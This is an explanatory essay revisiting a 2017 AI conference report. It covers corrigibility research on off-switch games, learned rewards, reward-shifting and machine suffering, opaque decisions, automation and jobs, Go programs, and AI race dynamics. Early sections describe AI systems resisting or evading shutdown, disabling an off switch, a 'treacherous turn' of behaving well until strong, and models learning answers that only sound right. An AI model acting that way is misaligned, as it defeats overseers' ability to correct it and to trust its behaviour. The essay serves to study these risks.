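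Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found another, in which the programmers make a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games.) In Carey's example there is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function contains a sign error. The error matters in half of those cases, and the AI then assigns a value of +54 to an outcome worth -50 to the person. This 5% chance of losing 50 lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, which is more than the person can hope to gain from it.

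Adding an off switch doesn't help. The AI learns something about the person's wishes from the order to shut down, but it interprets that information using the faulty function and carries on. Hard-coding obedience to the switch makes the game worth playing again, with an expected value of 0.9. Even then, the faulty version of the AI will take a route where nobody can press the switch, if there is one.

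The proofs in *The Off-Switch Game* still hold, but they apply only to an AI whose beliefs about the person are correct. People want an off switch mainly for cases where something has gone wrong, and those beliefs may be part of what went wrong. Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and suggested looking for designs that obey shutdown orders as long as one small, carefully checked piece of the program works.

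Carey had support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection that Alexander discussed in 2022. Suppose an AI's best guess is that people want the universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it has something to learn from them, but it can resist shutdown, find out that the colour is red, and then make red paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed the same gap and warned that a robot with other ways to learn what people want may disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

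Russell replied that the paperclip story only works if the AI starts out completely certain that people want paperclips, which a sensible designer would never allow. He added that an AI whose final picture of human values was 0.1% off would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky thought the error would be enormous, because any rule people now know how to write would lead an AI to values far from human ones. He also thought that once the AI expected further learning not to be worthwhile, it would have no reason to defer.

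Alexander did not feel qualified to say which side was right. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the disagreement was about whether an AI could end up with an "uncorrectably wrong model" of what people want. Carey's sign error, a small example, shows that such models are possible. How likely they are depends on how carefully people build the system, and we can't determine that from the off-switch theorem.

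*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that minor changes to three assumptions of the original game can produce an AI that resists correction. The assumptions are that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational and that asking for feedback carries no penalty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the AI five separate goals, including deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness and the task itself. He ranks them so that no gain on a lower goal can outweigh a loss on a higher one. This seems closer to Carey's advice than to Alexander's fifth point, since the AI no longer defers only because it is in doubt.

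### What developers adopted instead

The technical people Alexander spoke to thought reward uncertainty was possible but would need "a ground-up reimagining of reinforcement learning". No such reimagining took place in the mainstream of the field. In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a simpler way to learn a reward from people. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and says which is better. After many comparisons, a second program learns to predict the person's choices, and its predictions become the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano had spoken at the Asilomar workshop, and his co-authors included Amodei and Legg.

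Developers of language models later made this kind of training standard, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. Like inverse reinforcement learning, it avoids having to write human values down. It also involves less guesswork, because people say directly which behaviour they prefer. But it still assumes that the judges choose what is really better, which is the sort of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann described. If the judges consistently prefer answers that only sound right, the program will learn to give such answers.

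The usual version also lacks the doubt that was supposed to make an AI accept shutdown, since the trained program just pursues the learned reward. Alexander wrote in 2022 that modern training had no natural place for such doubt. Russell objected that this was true only of systems based on deep learning, the method behind nearly all leading models, and that future designs might combine deep learning with more programmable parts.

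### Raising every reward

The seventh point mentions the group People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners, which asks whether programs trained by reward and punishment could suffer. An expert called the problem trivial, relying on a theorem about shifting every reward by the same amount.

The mathematics is mostly right. Consider an endless task in which each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier (0.9 is the "discount factor"). Adding 20 to every reward adds 20 + 18 + 16.2 + … = 20 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 200 to the total. Every possible way of behaving gains the same 200, so the best one stays the best. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this as a harmless ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. A commenter called skippan thought it required a task without discounting, but the sum shows that it also holds for an endless task with steady discounting.

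Adding a constant to every reward can change the best behaviour if the program can end the task. Suppose each step in a maze loses 1 point and leaving stops the count. Leaving after one step loses 1 point, while wandering forever loses 10 with the same discounting, so the program should leave. If each step's reward rises by 20, leaving after one step earns 19 and wandering forever earns 190, so the program should stay. The theorem also describes only the best behaviour, and a half-trained program may respond to the change differently.

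Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't show whether a program suffers. If suffering depended on whether a number was below zero, developers could end it by raising all the rewards, without changing the program's behavior. If it depended on doing worse than expected, as another commenter, hnau, suggested, raising the rewards wouldn't help, because expectations would rise by the same amount. Suffering may also have little to do with reward. A founder of the group, commenting as bshlegeris, guessed that reinforcement learning is "only slightly and tangentially connected" to the ability to have good or bad experiences.

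He was agreeing with a commenter who had cited brain research. That research suggests that wanting something, enjoying it and learning from it depend on partly separate systems, and that experimenters can disturb one without disturbing the others. If so, a program could learn from rewards without enjoying or disliking anything. The expert had answered a question about behaviour rather than the group's question about experience.

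### Opaque decisions

Alexander's eighth point is about systems that can't give reasons for their decisions. He imagines an inmate who asks why he was denied parole and is told that nobody knows and that nobody could find out, even in principle. Alexander finds this "a hard pill to swallow", even if the system predicts reoffending better than any human judge.

One commenter proposed logging every step of the decision. Several programmers replied that the records already exist but are difficult to understand. A network might contain thousands or billions of numerical weights, and nobody learns anything from knowing that one of them rose by 0.03. Another commenter, jonathanpaulson, made the more practical suggestion of changing one fact at a time to see whether the decision changes. The inmate could then learn that he would have got parole if he had served another year. jonathanpaulson admitted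 that this explains a particular decision but not why the system's rule is a good one. It could also reveal reasons that people would rather not hear, such as that the inmate was born to a single mother.

Alexander also wondered whether people are any easier to interpret. He cited the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and offer plausible guesses instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. A parole board's stated reasons could be the same kind of guess. Jonathanpaulson joked that computers might only need a "pundit" AI to make up explanations afterwards. Today's language models do produce explanations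 for their answers, but these don't necessarily match the process that produced the answers.

The comparison with people is somewhat reassuring about parole, where the standard is a human board, but much less so about superintelligence. There, Alexander worried about the "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to get its way. An AI that shares human values and one that is waiting for more power could behave identically in every test, just as the losing chess player's moves fit several different motives. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish them, so Alexander wanted some way to "reach inside" and see what the system is "really thinking".

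## Jobs, the game of Go and the arms race

Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that most of the economists at Asilomar seemed convinced that technological unemployment was "real, important, and happening already". This surprised him, because he had thought economists still treated the idea as a fallacy. People had been predicting since the early nineteenth century that machines would leave them without work, and new jobs had always turned up.

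### The horse

One economist at the conference offered a history of the horse that shows how this pattern could break. The stirrup made horses more useful, and their numbers grew. The railway took over long journeys, but the number of horses still rose. Then the car arrived and the number fell. A new technology can therefore make workers more valuable or replace them. A pessimist could argue that the sewing machine was like the stirrup and that AI will be like the car.

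The railway did some of both. In Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018), a follow-up to the post, Alexander quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who says the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. Trains had taken their long-distance work by then, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled canal boats and hauled wagons over short distances. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine had spread, there were fewer than two million. Clark adds that every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered its feed.

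Cash machines had a similarly mixed effect on bank tellers. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in each American branch fell by more than a third. But branches were cheaper to run and the law was looser, so banks opened over 40% more of them in cities. The total number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. In Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Technological Unemployment* (2018), one reader objects that this is not a success story, because the whole workforce grew much faster.

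Several commenters on the original post thought the horse was a bad example, because horses were tools and not workers. One argued that when the car came, the people who had handled horses moved to better jobs and only their equipment went out of use, so horses were no more of a warning to humanity than cassette tapes. Another said that people can do many more things than horses ever could.

In reply to the second objection, Alexander wrote that horses still run in the Kentucky Derby, appear in historical films and delight ten-year-old girls. A species can keep some niches and still lose most of its jobs. He admitted that he didn't know whether people had so many more niches than horses that the comparison failed. The American figures fit his reply fairly well. There were about 20 million horses in 1915, 4.5 million in 1959 and 9 million more recently. In 2018 he also conceded that the point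 about tools was good.

The tools objection seems right about horses, but it doesn't show that people are safe. Comparative advantage is a better argument that they are. One commenter illustrated it with an AI that can make 3 million widgets or 4 million bits in an hour, and a person, Paul, who can make one of either. The AI gives up 1.33 bits for each widget it makes, while Paul gives up only one. If Paul makes widgets and sells them to the AI for 1.2 bits each, both gain, so Paul has something useful to do however good the AI gets.

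A commenter called EGI answered that Paul has to eat. If growing food takes land or energy that the AI's owners also want, they may bid up the price of food beyond anything Paul can earn. Comparative advantage guarantees that Paul can find a job, but not that he can live on the wages, which is Clark's point about the feed.

### The robot study and the poll

The economists' main evidence was a study of industrial robots by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Robots had spread faster in some industries than in others, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used each local labour market's mix of industries to estimate its exposure to robots. Employment and wages did worse in the more exposed areas. Those areas had not followed different trends before 1990, which makes it less likely that they were declining anyway.

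Alexander quoted an early version of the paper. The estimates then shrank:

| Version | Jobs lost per robot | Fall in wages from one more robot per 1,000 workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted in the post | about 7 | 1.2 to 1.6% |
| Working paper, March 2017 | about 3 to 5.6 | 0.25 to 0.5% |
| Published paper, 2020 | about 3.3 | 0.42% |

Some of the job figures are converted from changes in the share of people with jobs. The working paper version of *Robots and Jobs*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, gives a fall of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in that share, and Brown, writing for MIT's business school, gives 0.2 points for the published version. If 60% of adults work, there are about 1,670 adults for every 1,000 workers, so a fall of 0.2 points means about 3.3 fewer people with jobs for every 1,000 workers.

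Robots reduce employment in every version, but the published wage effect is only about a quarter to a third of the one Alexander reported. Local losses are also hard to convert into a national total. If a factory in Ohio buys robots and sells cheaper parts, a firm in Texas that uses those parts may hire more people. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves cautioned that net effects are difficult to measure, according to NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017).

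A friend warned Alexander that economists who go to AI conferences might be a biased sample, so he looked up a poll of leading American economists. He concluded that they were uncertain but leaned towards the theory. A commenter objected that the poll was about stagnant wages rather than unemployment.

The commenter was right. The poll by the Initiative on Global Markets (2014) at the University of Chicago had two questions, and Alexander's summary fits only the one about wages. Kent Clark Center's *Robots* lists every vote. Of the 45 economists, 15 agreed that automation was a central reason for stagnant median wages, 9 disagreed and 13 were uncertain. On the other question, 34 agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States, and only one disagreed.

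Acemoglu agreed with both statements. The post quotes Angus Deaton as saying that globalisation is not "anywhere near the threat that robots are", but in 2014 he strongly disagreed that automation was a central cause of stagnant wages. He may have changed his mind by 2017.

The economist David Friedman pointed out in the comments that if machines reduce the demand for labour, the result may be lower pay rather than unemployment. The poll therefore gives some support to the worry that automation hurts workers, but it contradicts the idea that economists in general expected it to cause unemployment. In September 2017 the economists' panels were asked directly about long-term unemployment, and the Economic Society of Australia (ESA) later put the same question to its own members. Alexander read the European panel's answers as showing that economists "really have no idea".

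### Truck drivers who code

In his third point, Alexander reported that many people hoped to solve the problem by teaching unemployed truck drivers to program. He was tempted to mock this, but he had read about a scheme that turned Kentucky coal miners into web developers and couldn't think of a good argument against it. He wanted to ask the panel how people would learn computer science when 30 to 50% of children fail high-school algebra, but the panel had moved on by the time he found the statistic.

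The attendee pitcairnZA remembered the discussion differently, saying that most of the economists and other attendees thought programming would suit a small minority of displaced workers and that the rest would need training for other jobs. In his reply, Alexander said "that one person" had been very keen on teaching computer science to everyone from the first grade, and that a later panel had been closer to pitcairnZA's view. This makes the enthusiasm sound much less widespread than the post does.

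The schemes worked on a small scale at best. Bit Source, a software company in Pikeville, Kentucky, had more than 900 applicants for about ten places when it set out to retrain miners in 2015. In 2019 Campbell Robertson reported in the *New York Times* that former students of Mined Minds, which ran coding courses in West Virginia, were calling its promise of jobs a fraud.

Alexander suggested in 2018 that credential requirements might be as much of an obstacle as a lack of ability. An office manager who lost her job could once have become a nurse after about six months of cheap training and some experience on the ward, but now she would need a four-year degree. If so, making it easier to enter ordinary occupations might help more people than teaching a few of them to code.

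### From factory robots to chatbots

A year after the post, Alexander went through the statistics himself and disagreed with the economists he had met. He was 70% confident that technological unemployment was not happening, or at least no more than in earlier eras.

The official unemployment rate was very low, so any hidden joblessness had to be among people who had stopped looking for work. The share of American men aged roughly 25 to 55 who were working or looking for work had fallen from about 97% in the 1950s to 88%. Most of the other 12% said they were disabled, studying, retired or looking after the home, and only about 1% of all men in the age group said they couldn't find a job. Alexander suspected that some of the others had given up on bad jobs and were giving a more respectable reason, but he could attribute only about 3 points of the decline to a lack of decent work. The decline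 had also been gradual since about 1960, which didn't match the sudden loss of factory jobs around 2000.

He was equally confident that there was technological *under*employment, in which machines take over middling jobs and push many people into worse ones. He found this more depressing in a way, since mass unemployment might at least persuade a government to pay everyone a basic income.

Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, gave the opening talk at Asilomar and helped to organise the scientific programme. The best evidence on today's AI and jobs comes from a paper he co-wrote, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026, and find no sign of widespread job losses. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had changed at the same rate as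 in less exposed ones. The researchers found nothing similar among experienced workers.

This does not mean that 19% of those young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, for example, a fall from 100 to 89 in the exposed ones would produce the same gap. Some of the gap could have other causes, such as the rise in interest rates that made technology companies cut back around the time ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025, although it had controlled for other economic shocks. The gap has widened steadily since then, so a brief post-pandemic correction is a less convincing explanation.

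The economists of 2017 therefore seem to have been early and perhaps right about the direction, but most of them were thinking about different workers. The first version of Brynjolfsson's paper found that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. That decline came at about the time when a truck driver's child who took the advice to learn programming in 2017 would have been looking for a first job.

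### Grading centuries of Go

Go players were delighted to see AlphaGo, which had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, perform their art at a superhuman level. Alexander had expected them to resent it. One master said he would have "slapped" a student for playing one of AlphaGo's winning strategies. Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

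Some attendees thought Go programs could be useful beyond the game. Brilliant players had competed for centuries and gradually refined their methods. If a program could rate each move, historians could find out whether the players had come close to the human limit or had ignored whole families of good moves because of conformity or politics. They might also learn which institutions and habits of thought produced the best play. Alexander hoped that people would then have twenty or thirty years to apply the lessons to other fields before AI took those over too.

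One commenter, dansimonicouldbewrong, thought this rested on a mistake. He argued that the Go masters had done exactly as well as human minds could, because that was how well they had done. In his view, the brain contains no pure intelligence for conformity to interfere with.

This disagreement is testable. If players were already as good as human brains allow, seeing a program's moves shouldn't help them much. Minkyu Shin and colleagues tested something close to this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They took 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 and used a superhuman program to compare each with the move it would have chosen. For example, if the program's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player had lost three percentage points.

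The quality of play hardly changed for over six decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victories. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and the quality of these new moves improved. Some of the improvement must have come from memorising what the programs did. But human brains did not change in 2016, so the professionals had been playing below their potential, much as Alexander suspected. The study doesn't show which institutions or habits had held them back, which is the lesson he wanted to apply elsewhere.

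The program is also an imperfect judge of play. In the post, AlphaGo's creators were already trying to understand "truly optimal play", but in October 2017 DeepMind announced a new version that had beaten the one Lee Sedol faced by 100 games to none. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) showed that an opponent trained to find mistakes could beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, in more than 97% of games. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. One of the researchers, a good amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. A program like this can still grade ordinary professional games, because it is much better than the players in most positions, but its evaluations can be wrong.

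### Two teams and a safety test

Alexander argued in his ninth point that if two teams racing to build superintelligence are equally close and the first to finish gains a huge advantage, both will probably skip the safety testing.

A small example shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. Two teams that make the same choice each have an even chance of winning, but a team that skips testing always beats one that doesn't. An untested system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each team loses 50. The average results are as follows, with Team A's first:

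| | Team B tests | Team B skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Team A tests** | 50, 50 | −10, 70 |
| **Team A skips** | 70, −10 | 30, 30 |

Team A does better by skipping whatever Team B does, since it gets 70 instead of 50 if Team B tests and 30 instead of −10 if Team B skips. The same is true for Team B, so both skip and get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had tested. Neither team has to be reckless or ignorant of the danger for this to happen.

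The result depends heavily on the prize for coming first. A commenter called Tekhno doubted that the prize would be so large, because a superintelligence would still have to move things around in the physical world, and thinking faster doesn't make delivery trucks go 100 times faster. Suppose first place is worth 60 and second place 40. A team that skips testing while its rival tests now gets 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 38, which is less than the 50 it would get by testing. Each team will therefore want to test if it trusts the other to test. If it expects the other to skip, it should still skip, because skipping gives it 30 and testing gives it 22.

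With the larger prize, each team gains by breaking a promise to test, so somebody has to enforce the rule. Reassurance may be enough with the smaller one. Alexander proposed regulation within countries and cooperation between them, which seems sensible because there is no world government to enforce a rule on everybody. The Principles also asked teams to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety.

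But Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who all attended the conference, had modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) and found that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is level with its rival has more reason to cut corners on safety than one that wrongly thinks it is far ahead. Contact could therefore help if it builds trust, but do harm if it mainly reveals who is winning.

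The attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans, and some had good connections in their own governments. They realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. The programme in Conn lists one speaker from a Chinese company, Andrew Ng of Baidu. Alexander asked any reader who was a Chinese or Russian AI scientist, or knew one, to get in touch.

Contacts with China have grown much since then. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both spoken at Asilomar, joined the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang in starting the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. They met again in Venice later that year and in Shanghai in 2025.

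Governments have moved more slowly. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in November 2023, and American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is a real agreement between rivals, but neither gives up much, and it does not stop a company or a country from skipping tests to finish first.

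Alexander's appeal to Russians has had much less follow-up. Russia was not among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the scientists' dialogues have mainly brought together Chinese and Western researchers. This may matter less for a race to superintelligence than it seemed to in 2017, since the leading developers are American and Chinese.
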